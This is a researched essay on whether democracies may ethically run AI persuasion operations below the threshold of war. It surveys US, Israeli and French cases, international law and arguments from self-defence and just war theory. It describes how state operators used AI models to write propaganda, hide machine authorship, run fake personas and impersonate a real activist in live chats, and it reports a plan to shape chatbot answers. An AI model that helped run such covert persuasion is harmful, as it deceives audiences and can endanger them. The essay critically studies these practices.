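# Can democracies ethically deploy AI persuasion operations below the threshold of war?

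## What these operations are and what democracies already do

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to change what an audience believes or does through communication rather than force. Such operations long predate AI. In an essay on their legal limits, Malzac recounts that American forces scattered more than 100 million leaflets in the first 125 days of the Korean War, and that under President Carter the CIA passed dissident writings and cassette tapes to people behind the Iron Curtain. In the 2020s, operators began handing this work to AI models, which can write and translate material and answer people who reply.

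Both democracies and autocracies run these operations, often below the threshold of war, a range that covers hostile or competitive acts between states that fall short of armed conflict. People disagree about whether democracies may do so. Some argue that they may because their adversaries already do. Others would permit it under rules adapted from just war theory, which concerns when and how a state may fight. A third group accepts only open and truthful persuasion, and a fourth thinks that covert persuasion is wrong but that governments must sometimes use it anyway.

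### Terms

A 2009 study by RAND, an American policy research institute, defined influence operations broadly, including military and economic means as well as words if they served to shape the attitudes or decisions of foreigners. Under that definition, a naval exercise off a rival's coast could qualify. A narrower definition that covers only communication suits an ethical inquiry better, because warships and messages raise different moral questions. An AI persuasion operation is then an influence operation in which AI models write or tailor messages, converse with people or run accounts, while humans set the aims.

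Deception means causing false beliefs about a message's content or its sender. A government that posts accurate casualty figures under the name of an invented local nurse therefore deceives its readers.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, and it doesn't require lying. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, gives an example from Entorno Diario, a Spanish-language news site with links to the Pentagon. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the victim had gone to a hospital farther away. The murder happened and the hospital is more than two years late. The article implies that the company is to blame for her death, which those facts do not support. If the writer wanted readers to believe that, the article was also deceptive, and the two wrongs often occur together.

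The last set of terms describes how a message identifies its source. An attributed message gives its true source. For example, the French foreign ministry answers false claims about France through an account called French Response. An unattributed message hides its source, as when a video about a minister's corruption appears on a channel that names no owner. A misattributed message gives a false source. In June 2025, a network of fake accounts shared what looked like a screenshot of a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing Iran, but the BBC had never published it.

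Many cases fall between open and hidden. A website may name its government sponsor on a page that hardly anyone opens, and officials call the site "overt" because of that disclosure. Roy Revie, who studied American military news sites as a doctoral student in 2015, argued that they still deceive, because they disguise their source by looking like newsrooms and leave readers to find out who is speaking.

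### What AI changes

The cost of covert campaigns used to be an accidental ethical restraint on governments. A campaign needed writers, translators and people to run the accounts, so governments had a reason to save it for aims they cared about. Any of these people might also refuse the work or talk to a journalist, and replacing them with a model without safeguards removes that check.

These operations have already grown in volume. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little prompting) had opened and run thousands of fake accounts. US officials and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. One firm, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and got about 1,000 of them working. Its agents posted for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu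 before an Israeli election. Its co-founder called this defensive research and said the agents' comments had not been very successful.

Language barriers once protected some populations from foreign persuasion, because few foreign services could spare fluent writers to target a small population, and clumsy grammar exposed many operators. Analysts who spoke to TPS-IL for *Inside Iran's Hidden War* (2026) thought that AI was removing that barrier for Tehran. AI removes it for all other operators too.

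Tailored messages are harder to challenge in public. Journalists and opponents can see a broadcast or a poster and answer it, but when each reader gets a separate version, nobody else can object to what that reader saw. Two-way conversation raises a further problem, because a person who argues with a persona for an evening gives time and perhaps trust to someone who does not exist. Using many personas also misleads readers, even if every post is true, because fifty invented neighbours who agree with one another create a false impression of what the neighbourhood thinks.

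None of this shows that the campaigns work. A 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* found that American readers were nearly as persuaded by model-written text as by real covert propaganda from abroad, but reading a passage in an experiment differs greatly from seeing it in a crowded feed. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta still treated the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, while granting that AI raises both their quantity and their quality. If the effects are weak, the campaigns do less harm, but they also do less good to weigh against the deception.

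### The American record

The current American sites date back to 2008, when US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, sought contractors for the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. General Dynamics Information Technology won the contract, and the program launched ten news-style websites for readers in the Middle East and South Asia. Congress cut the funding in 2014, but many of the sites continued under new names. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the analysis firm Graphika described well over 100 accounts, some with AI-generated profile photos, that had promoted pro-Western stories before Twitter and Meta removed them. The accounts had almost no audience. The Pentagon ordered a review of its clandestine online work.

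The review did not end the interest in AI. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025) reported in August 2025 on a Special Operations Command wish list of technology for the next five to seven years. Alongside cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons, the command sought a contractor to supply AI agent systems that would "increase the scale of influence operations". Its staff complained that the online world moves too fast for soldiers to keep up, and wanted a program to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that humans oversee and decide in all the command's uses of AI, and that its internet operations do not target the American public. The wish list is evidence of what the command wants, but does not show that anyone has built it. The aim is still troubling, because suppressing dissenting arguments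 means giving up on answering them.

In April 2026 the public learned of two news sites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, that claim to investigate what regional media overlook. According to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026), each site discloses, through an "About" link at the bottom of the page, that it is the product of a media organization "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". Their Instagram accounts carry no such disclosure, although the platform's rules require a label on state media. Two specialists in synthetic media judged that an Al-Fassel newsreader was probably AI-generated, one of them because he almost never blinks. A video with an AI-generated picture of a futuristic Gaza drew nearly 1.7 million views. There is decent evidence that the sites use AI for pictures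 and presenters, but much less evidence about who or what writes the articles.

Some of the articles are misleading. One described Yemen's Houthi militia as "largely disintegrated" a day before it fired cruise missiles at Israel. Another reported Iranian threats against the American University of Beirut and left out the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian schools that had prompted them. An energy analyst whom Al-Fassel quoted told The Intercept that the site had never contacted him and that he had not known of its link to the US government.

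DiResta, a co-author of the 2022 study, traced code shared by the two sites and found five more, with readers in Latin America, Ukraine, the Indo-Pacific and elsewhere. This network buys advertising and mostly does without fake followers. Its main X accounts got over 67 million views, more than 56 million of them from 227 posts by Entorno Diario's Spanish account. The English counterpart posted similar content but got 2,426 views from 135 posts, so DiResta infers that somebody paid for the Spanish audience. DiResta checked 42 Entorno articles and found them mostly accurate, with one major error that confused two criminal gangs. The slant came from the choice of stories. About 70 per cent of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region in a good light.

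General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor from 2008, runs Google advertisements for all seven sites, but DiResta points out that advertising records do not establish who commands the network. There is firmer evidence on whether the small print tells readers who funds the sites. Many users sensed something odd, and some asked X's chatbot Grok whether particular posts were true. One thought Al-Fassel was an Israeli outlet. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one user who correctly named the US government as the funder. People who post replies are not representative of all readers, but they are surely more suspicious than the average reader who scrolls past.

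*The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026), published in June, describes a newer site in Spanish and English, La Tilde. It mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations, including the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A small link at the foot of the page leads to a disclosure with the same wording as those on Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. The site credits "dozens of freelance reporters and content creators" but names none of them. The Intercept ran articles through an AI-text detector, which flagged several in both languages as wholly or partly AI-written, though such detectors sometimes give false positives. The site's promotional video is clearer evidence of AI use, because it shows a newspaper with a gibberish headline.

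An unnamed defence official told Biddle that La Tilde belongs to Special Operations Command South, which handles special forces missions in Latin America. Asked about this, the command's spokesman sent back the text of the "About" page. US Southern Command, the regional headquarters, denied any link. La Tilde is still the best American example of peacetime persuasion, because it is aimed at readers across a region where the United States is at peace with most governments. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News began in 2023 and continued into the war with Iran, so some of their output was published in wartime.

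Money does little to restrain these operations. The Pentagon asked Congress for over $209 million for its military information support operations in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Reason (2025). According to the same article, the US military had previously spread a rumour about pork in Chinese vaccines. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, called the cost of running such websites a "rounding error" in the defence budget and suggested that they escape scrutiny for that reason.

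### Other democracies

The most fully documented case outside the United States probably involves Israel. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50 fake profiles on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, named the network PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but posted little until January 2025, five months before Israel and Iran went to war. They kept posting after the ceasefire.

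On 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were reportedly still bombing Tehran's Evin Prison, one account posted an AI-generated video of the strike, and international news outlets republished it as real. Within the hour, other accounts were telling residents that the area was safe and that they should go to the prison and free the inmates. Later the network shared a fake song by three Iranian musicians, all former prisoners, with the words changed to call for revolt. One of the three, Toomaj Salehi, had earlier received a death sentence, which a court overturned. Both episodes endangered people who had never agreed to take part.

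Few people seem to have responded. Most of the posts calling for a march on the prison got almost no engagement, though one reached 46,000 views. Fittarelli and colleagues rate an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, as the most likely operator, but say they cannot prove it. Their next candidate is an American agency, so both leading suspects work for democracies. Dawn, a Pakistani daily, reports that Israeli newspapers separately uncovered Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used fake personas and AI to promote the son of Iran's last shah.

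Israel also pays for persuasion that it declares. Since August 2025 it has had a contract with Clock Tower X, an American consultancy that runs at least 11 websites with names such as Paxpoint and Fact Signal. Each looks independent at first glance but carries a notice that the firm operates it "on behalf of the State of Israel". The contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, calls for material that will shape the answers of AI chatbots. Brad Parscale, the firm's head, cites its public filings as proof of transparency. But someone who asks a chatbot about Iran might not see the notice on the website behind the answer. The newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites, so for now the worry is about what the campaign is designed to do.

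France has debated influence operations more publicly. In 2021 its armed forces published a doctrine for online influence, the Ministère des Armées' *Éléments publics de doctrine militaire de lutte informatique d'influence (L2I)*. According to Meta-Defense's *The French armies engage in Social Warfare* (2021), it provides for action on social networks against terrorist groups and rival states. In 2022 influence became the sixth "strategic function" of French national security, and a French officer writing for CyberCercle (2025) describes a joint military capability being developed. The officer discusses AI as something adversaries might use on a large scale, while members of the Assemblée nationale, debating a national influence strategy, have discussed it as a cheap way to amplify information campaigns. The doctrine was still developing in September 2026, when Bansept's *Convaincre pour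 vaincre* (2026) examined its construction for the research institute Ifri.

### What international law permits

The two rules that matter most are sovereignty and non-intervention. Sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its territory, clearly bars some methods, such as flying leaflets into another country's airspace, but how it applies to online messages is unsettled. France holds that any unauthorised penetration of computer systems on its territory may breach sovereignty, while a 2017 memo by the Pentagon's top lawyer treated sovereignty as a principle without independent legal effect. Posting on a foreign platform doesn't involve penetrating a computer system, so non-intervention is the more relevant rule for most influence operations. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a wrongful intervention must bear on matters a state may decide freely,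 such as its political system or foreign policy, and must use coercion.

Elections clearly meet the first condition, so the remaining question is mostly whether an operation is coercive. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law* (Benincasa, 2023) describes coercion as making the target state do what it would not willingly have done. Governments disagree on when disinformation could do this. Germany looks at scale and effects. Poland and New Zealand accept that a broad campaign can be coercive if it affects a sovereign function, and Britain thinks covert interference in an electoral process could sometimes be coercive. On Benincasa's reading, Canada and Finland do not think disinformation can coerce, and the United States, Italy and the Netherlands take positions in between. When Benincasa wrote, no state had directly accused another of breaking international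 law through disinformation. Malzac concludes that a democracy has ample room for lawful influence operations and should use it, under the slogan "influence forward".

That may be right as law and still leave the moral question almost entirely open. Non-intervention protects states from coercion, and the coercion test doesn't cover the wrong done to a voter who is deceived. Governments also shape the rule themselves, because customary law grows out of what they do and what they believe the law requires, and those with influence programmes have reason to keep the threshold high. They are stricter in their political language. Britain, the United States and Australia all separate open foreign influence, which they accept, from foreign activity that is covert, deceptive or coercive, as the House of Lords Library explains, and Britain calls the second kind illegitimate interference. A government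 that applies this distinction to operations against it needs a reason not to apply it to its own. Breaking the target country's law doesn't settle whether an operation is wrong either, since a dictatorship may well ban truthful foreign reporting, and few people would think it wrong to publish it there.

### States A, B and C

An invented case helps to keep the disagreements apart. Democracy A finds that autocracy B is running a covert AI campaign in state C, a partner of A, before a vote there. None of the three is at war with another. A can respond in one of three ways:

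1. It publishes true material under its own name.
2. It publishes true material through invented local personas.
3. It spreads falsehoods about B's allies.

AI could do the writing in all three. The first is attributed and truthful, though A could still make it manipulative by choosing what to include, as Entorno Diario's editors did. The second deceives people in C about who is talking to them and how many of their fellow citizens agree. The third deceives them about the facts, and very likely about the sender too, since A would be unlikely to put its name to it. La Tilde and others like it fall between the first and the second, because they name their sponsor truthfully but where few readers look. PRISONBREAK combined the second and the third.

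A's lawyers could easily clear the signed material and would probably clear the personas too, while warning that Britain might view covert activity around an election differently. Even the falsehoods might be lawful under the Canadian or Finnish view, because C's government would remain free to hold its vote and count it. The law may not forbid any of the three, so A may need a moral or prudential reason to refuse one.

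## The argument that adversaries will do it anyway

The obvious defence A's officials could give for the invented personas is that B already fills C's social media with fake citizens and will carry on whatever A decides, so restraint would disadvantage A without protecting the people of C. People who say "they will do it anyway" may mean that A's choice makes no difference, that A is defending itself, that B has lost the right to complain, that all states accept deception, or that matching B will make it stop. These arguments need different facts to support them, and only some of the arguments concern the people A would deceive.

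### The case as its holders make it

Malzac, a senior paralegal at an American joint military command, starts with rivals' influence operations. US intelligence concluded that Russia, Iran, Hezbollah, Cuba and Venezuela all tried in some way to influence the 2020 presidential election. In Germany in 2016, a Russian campaign spread a fabricated story that migrants had raped a Russian-German girl called Lisa, to weaken support for Angela Merkel's immigration policy. North Korea had about 7,000 people working on propaganda by the end of 2017.

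Malzac argues that democracies can't stop adversaries' influence operations by defence alone, because they protect free expression and so cannot shut off falsehoods at home, and because technology continues to favour attackers. The Pentagon had already reached the same conclusion about hacking and adopted a strategy called "defend forward". "Influence forward" would extend that strategy to persuasion. Congress had also clarified, in the defence authorisation act for 2020, that the Pentagon may run information operations, including in response to malicious influence by a foreign power. The acting assistant secretary of defence for special operations argued that the United States "must accept that influence is an integral aspect of modern warfare".

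International law specialists Grimal and Pollard go further in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They propose that every state is in "perpetual self-defense" because its rivals never stop trying to manipulate it. They add "self-defense by proxy", in which a state uses propaganda as part of a long-term strategy to destabilise an adversary that might one day attack. They admit that their conclusions are controversial. In *Deception as the Way of Warfare*, Ducheine and Pijpers argue that states have always used influence to change their opponents' behaviour, and that cyberspace has mostly replaced pamphlets and radio with something much faster.

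This argument has considerable merit. An autocracy can block a democracy's broadcasters and jail people who repost their reports, while its own staff can open accounts on the democracy's platforms in minutes. If the democracy did nothing, people in a third country might hear only the autocracy's side.

But Malzac's conclusions are narrower than the slogan. Malzac considers a proposal by Shawn Creamer, a US Army colonel, to overtly and covertly stir up instability among North Korea's leaders, and rejects it as unlawful intervention. Malzac instead recommends messages urging North Korean decision-makers to obey the UN resolutions on missiles and nuclear tests, and insists that such operations stay lawful, since audiences judge a message partly by whether they trust the sender. Anyone who cites the essay to support the invented neighbours in C must also address its insistence on lawfulness.

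The Cold War record also offers little support for using invented personas. Malzac quotes the journalist Tim Weiner's judgement that President Carter's covert programme hastened the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union. The Lowy Institute's *Should democracies ever lie?* calls it largely a myth that skilful American information operations won the Cold War. Even if Weiner is right, the CIA was passing on the work of real dissidents, so the episode supports helping real people who have something to say.

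### What the adversaries are doing

Two AI companies have published evidence of what states do with their models, and both rate the reach of each operation on the same scale. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed it for investigators who come across a campaign while it is still running. They can't see whether readers have changed their minds, and often don't know what the operators wanted. However, a campaign has to put its material in front of people before it can persuade them, and investigators can track how far the material travels. Nimmo sorts operations into six categories:

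1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the communities where it began.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

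Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose misuse of Claude models the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more that used ChatGPT. The table gives the companies' own findings on who was responsible and how far the material spread.

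| Operation | Who was behind it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and Telegram content in the Central African Republic | Russian operator linked to foreign intelligence | Four |
| Articles and broadcast copy for Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | People supplying Russian state media | None given |
| "Soft war" planning and content | Three Iranian state institutions | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three |
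| Posts about American data centres and tariffs (two campaigns) | Operators probably in China | One |
| About 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages | French advertising agency; no government direction found | Two |
| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | Istanbul technology company | Two |
| Impersonation of activists to reach Iranians | People tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Two |
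| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh; no state or party direction found | Three |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Probably a local operator; no government involvement found | One |

Russia's operation in the Central African Republic did the most to reach a real audience. One Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. The operator told the model to include praise of Russia and attacks on France, and to remove signs that a machine had written the text. Claude also drafted staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and scored journalists' articles to help decide whom to fire. The operator also wanted it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.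 Claude refused, and the operator then made the accusations through anonymous sources.

In the second Russian case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles. Other outlets repeated them, making one source look like several. The same person spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. Moldova is about the closest real-world match to state C. Anthropic matched one of these posts to a Telegram message with roughly 2,000 views and confirmed that material from another user in this group reached Russian airwaves. It couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

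Iran's three institutions wanted more than posts, and Claude gave them doctrine manuals, systems of fake personas and plans to work in 20 languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the institutions attributed false claims to American research institutes such as Brookings and RAND. Much of the output that Anthropic found in circulation was on Iranian platforms, where it reached Iranians, so this adversary campaign was partly domestic propaganda.

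The Chinese cases are smaller, and it is less certain who ran them. In one, the operators posed as Americans complaining that data centres pushed up electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private company with provincial governments among its clients. In the other, the operators attacked American tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not identify the institution involved, though the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. Hardly anyone engaged with most of the posts.

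The premise is true, since Russia and Iran run AI persuasion operations abroad and China very probably does. The United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States, does too, so the practice is not limited to adversaries. But Anthropic reports that most of the campaigns' content drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest audiences came through state media with their own FM, satellite or television channels. Russia was already broadcasting by radio before it used chatbots. A democracy that responded with fake accounts would be copying what seems to be the least effective part of these campaigns.

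There are reasons to distrust the low ratings. Each company sees only how people use its own models, and OpenAI notes that Chinese strategy favours models that operators run on their own machines. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. OpenAI has an interest in the matter too, because one network in its report falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

The scale of an operation can also be misleading. Nimmo points out that 126 million Americans may have seen Facebook posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake accounts, but that this figure can't measure the agency's impact. The two opposing rallies the agency organised in Houston in 2016 looked alarming until investigators learned that fewer than a dozen people had come to one and about 60 to the other. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets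 a stricter test, under which an operation has an effect only if people behave differently than they would have without it. None of the eleven cases comes with such evidence.

An operation can rate low on the Breakout Scale and still seriously harm a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for missing campaigns that don't need a wide audience. In the exiles' operation, an AI agent copied a real activist's Telegram account, learned the activist's style from about 8,400 posts and held live political conversations with people who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The operation rates only Category Two, although Iranians who discuss politics with the wrong person can go to prison.

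Nimmo designed the scale for any operation, so it also applies to those run by democracies. The PRISONBREAK network, which is probably Israeli, got its fake prison video into international news. By Nimmo's definitions that is at least Category Four, as high as anything in the two companies' reports.

### "It makes no difference whether we do it"

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines this excuse. Its main example is a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else would do the job otherwise. British politicians defended arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Most people distrust the excuse because a contract killer could use it too. But anyone who judges actions only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

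Bernard Williams gave the problem its best-known form. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* describes George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a job in chemical warfare research, which George opposes, and tells him that the job will still exist if he refuses it. In Williams's original, the job would then go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams didn't think it obvious that George must accept. It matters to George that he would be the one doing the research, and a theory that counts only outcomes makes him responsible for what others do if he refuses.

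Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* examines governments' use of this excuse, which it calls the inconsequence argument. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen distinguishes harms that substitute for one another from harms that add up. Tear gas sales can be substitutes, because if Britain refuses to sell and the United States sells the same gas instead, protesters suffer the same harm.

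A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Suppose an action causes an amount of harm H, and others would cause a share q of that same harm anyway. Abstaining then prevents only:

(1 − q) × H

If an arms sale would injure 100 people and q is 0.9, refusing to sell spares ten of them. If q is 1, refusing spares nobody, and the only reasons left to refuse are ones like George's.

Suppose that B's campaign deceives 40,000 people in C whatever A does, and that A's personas would deceive 30,000, of whom 6,000 have also fallen for B's campaign. A's campaign would then raise the number of people deceived from 40,000 to 64,000. Even if the 6,000 count as people who would have suffered the harm anyway, q is only 6,000 divided by 30,000, or 0.2, so abstaining prevents 80 per cent of the harm that A would do.

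That estimate is too favorable to A, because the 6,000 would now believe in two sets of invented citizens. The value of q could approach 1 only if A's personas reached only people whom B had already deceived, and replaced B's deception instead of adding to it. Rival campaigns don't usually work like that, because each side mostly finds readers who already lean its way, and B has no reason to withdraw when A arrives. B might well expand its campaign in reply, which would increase A's contribution further.

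Some of the harm, such as a general loss of trust in what strangers post, is spread too thinly to count person by person. Glover has an argument for this too. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the whole harm. A state that adds its fake accounts to everyone else's is likewise responsible for its share.

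The excuse fits contractors better than it fits A. If a firm turns down the work of building A's personas, a competitor will probably take it, so q for that firm may be close to 1. Its staff are in George's position. Glover distrusts people who refuse in such cases merely to keep their hands clean, since others may suffer for it. He calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, but not through him. A hardly faces this conflict between clean hands and good results, because its refusal would mean fewer people deceived.

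Refusing to run these operations also has side effects. Glover observes that a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons can still campaign against them, but will look like a hypocrite. A democracy would have the same trouble denouncing an adversary's AI personas while running its own. Glover adds that a famous person's refusal does more good than an obscure person's, and few states are as prominent as the large democracies.

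### Self-defence

Self-defence is a better argument because it depends on what A's campaign would achieve. In ordinary morality, people may do things to an attacker that they may not do to others, provided they need to. B's operators are the attackers, but the people who would read posts from A's personas are B's victims, and a right to resist B does not obviously include a right to deceive them.

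States and companies can act against the operators directly without lying to the public. Malzac mentions that the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in the 2016 election, and that in October 2020 it seized 92 internet domains that Iranian agents were using for disinformation. Anthropic closed the accounts described in its report and passed details to other companies. It found the Russian operation in Bangui through a tip from outside researchers.

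These methods aren't always enough. Banned operators come back under new names, and closing a Claude account didn't take Radio Lengo Songo off the air. A's case for doing more is strongest where B owns the transmitter. But fake accounts on X would do little for radio listeners in Bangui, while an honest station might help them. To justify personas as defence, A would have to show that they undo B's deception and that signed material cannot, and nobody in this debate has shown either.

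Grimal and Pollard's perpetual self-defence would avoid that burden, but it would permit too much. If every state is always defending itself, then so is B, and its campaign in C also counts as defence. Iran's institutions already describe their propaganda as a religious and strategic duty in a "soft war". If both sides can invoke the right at any moment, neither can use it to decide when to stop. Grimal and Pollard are also concerned with the threat of a grave use of force, and they accept that bombarding a rival's population with anti-vaccine messages, though harmful, falls outside the law on self-defence.

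These arguments rely heavily on calling influence "war". *Influence War and Ethics* (2024) gives conceptual and moral reasons against treating foreign influence as war. It also warns against concentrating on single features such as a hidden speaker, and finds no simple line between permissible and impermissible influence. That warning is fair, because some sources need anonymity to stay alive. But besides hiding a source, A's personas pose as citizens of C who don't exist.

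### Forfeiture and the rules of the game

People also say that B has forfeited its right to complain, which is often true between governments. If B's foreign minister protested about A's personas while B ran thousands of fake accounts, few people would take the protest seriously. A could probably also deceive B's propaganda officials without wronging them much, for example by feeding them false information about which of their accounts A had detected.

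But the people of C can still complain. They did nothing to A, and B's conduct can't take away their rights. A burglar has little standing to object if his victim takes his television, but that doesn't entitle the victim to take one from the house next door. Skerker, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, holds that it is presumptively immoral for liberal states to send deceptive or manipulative messages to audiences who aren't liable, meaning people who haven't forfeited their right against such treatment by their own conduct. A newspaper reader in C surely isn't liable.

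The claim that deception is a rule of the game has a similar gap. A poker player who bluffs wrongs nobody, because everyone at the table has agreed to play. Spies and diplomats may have accepted similar rules, but C's voters have not. Ducheine and Pijpers are right that deception is an old part of warfare, but soldiers know the enemy will try to fool them, whereas someone reading about hospital budgets in a local Facebook group has no such warning.

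Even governments probably don't accept the rule. They expel diplomats over influence campaigns, which would be a strange response to a move they considered legitimate. Corn argues in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* that international law should treat strategic covert deception as a form of coercion, and therefore a breach of the ban on intervention. Malzac, relying on the law professor Duncan Hollis, thinks that influence isn't normally coercive because it aims at willing change. Most governments have not gone as far as Corn. But if specialists on the democratic side want to outlaw a practice, and governments punish it when they are the targets, then not everyone has agreed to it.

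### Matching B to deter it

The last argument is that B will stop if it suffers the same treatment. If that worked, a short campaign by A might spare C years of deception by B. But B must know that A is responsible and that A will stop if B does, and the campaign must hurt B's leaders enough for them to care. Covert personas make it hard for B to know that A is responsible, because they are meant to hide who runs them. A could tell B privately, but B could then embarrass A by revealing the secret. In the invented case, A would also be deceiving C's citizens to send a message to B's government.

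There is very little evidence that matching an adversary's operations deters them. Pishtaz News and PRISONBREAK were both addressing Iranians by early 2025, yet Anthropic was still shutting down accounts at three Iranian propaganda institutions between December 2025 and August 2026. These events give no sign that matching works, but they don't prove that it fails, since Iran might have done even more without this pressure.

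The Internet Research Agency did decline. According to Nimmo, its campaign worked across several platforms and affected policy in late 2016, but had no breakout in November 2018 and was confined to a single platform by October 2019. Over that period, the platforms started removing its accounts and journalists exposed its methods. Both are likelier causes of the decline than any American personas, which had almost no audience.

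Matching adversaries' deception could also make matters worse. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that a leader in US special operations has warned that such deception makes a large conflict more likely. Other officials told Tucker that AI will make an already "much less transparent" information environment even harder to read. If they are right, a second government that adds fakes during a crisis increases the danger for everyone, including itself.

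Publishing embarrassing truths might deter B better than covert personas would. If A published documents under its own name about the foreign property of B's leaders, B would know who had done it and how to make it stop. There is no good evidence that this would work either, but it meets conditions for deterrence that covert personas don't.

### A's three options

A democracy may publish true material under its own name, provided that it doesn't mislead by omission. It doesn't need an adversary's misconduct to justify this, since it would be allowed to do so even if the adversary did nothing. The adversary's campaign is still a good reason to publish sooner, in the languages of the country being targeted, and with enough money to reach people there.

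B's conduct does not justify the invented local personas. They would deceive more people in C, who have neither forfeited their right not to be deceived nor waived it. Self-defence could justify the personas only if A had evidence that they would stop people believing B's falsehoods and that signed material would not. An official who has that evidence should rely on it, and does not need the claim that B would do it anyway.

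Falsehoods about B's allies fail for the same reasons, and they do more damage, because two governments would then be lying to people in C about the facts before a vote. Malzac is the most committed defender of "influence forward", but his case for it rests on legitimacy and lawful messages, so A couldn't cite even him to support these falsehoods.

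## The case for permission under rules adapted from just war theory

Some defenders of covert persuasion agree that B's misconduct doesn't free A to do as it likes, but they would let A act under rules taken from just war theory. This tradition treats war as a great evil that a government may sometimes have to choose, and sets conditions for choosing it. Under the conditions for going to war, called jus ad bellum, a state needs a just cause, normally the defence of itself or others against aggression. A legitimate authority must make the decision with the right intention, as a last resort, with some prospect of success, and without expecting harm out of proportion to the good at stake. Under the rules for conduct in war, called jus in bello, soldiers must aim only at legitimate targets (discrimination), and each attack must also be proportionate.

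An essay in Small Wars Journal extends the theory to persuasion with few reservations. It calls information warfare a valuable ethical tool against those who threaten the international order, and argues that the United States can use it ethically by following just war principles. But A isn't at war, and a theory about when a government may start killing people doesn't obviously apply to lying to them.

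### Rules for force short of war

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just war theorist, noticed a similar gap in the case of limited violence. In a preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, he wrote that no-fly zones, pinpoint missile strikes and CIA operations may be acts of war in law, but that it is common sense to recognise them as very different from war. He called the ethics of such measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of force short of war. Brunstetter and Braun's *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013) was the first systematic attempt to work out the details.

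Brunstetter and Braun had two main reasons for wanting separate rules. First, some wrongs, such as a bombing by a terrorist group in a lawless border region, are more than the police can handle but don't justify a war. Second, American officials defended drone strikes as a way to avoid larger wars, so each strike looked like restraint, and the test of last resort was no longer applied to the strike itself. Strikes in Pakistan increased sixfold under President Obama. The table shows how Brunstetter and Braun adjust the usual criteria.

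| Criterion | In war | For force short of war |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Defence of oneself or others against serious aggression | Lesser wrongs also count, such as an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of citizens |
| Last resort | The state has tried the reasonable alternatives to war | The state has tried some peaceful measures, though the test is less exacting |
| Proportionality | Expected harm is not excessive for the good sought | The state works out the most force that would be just, and doesn't treat it as a first step towards more |
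| Probability of escalation | No separate criterion | The action is unlikely to lead to war |
| Right intention | The state pursues the just cause and not some other gain | The state aims to end a specific threat while protecting the rights of people on the other side |
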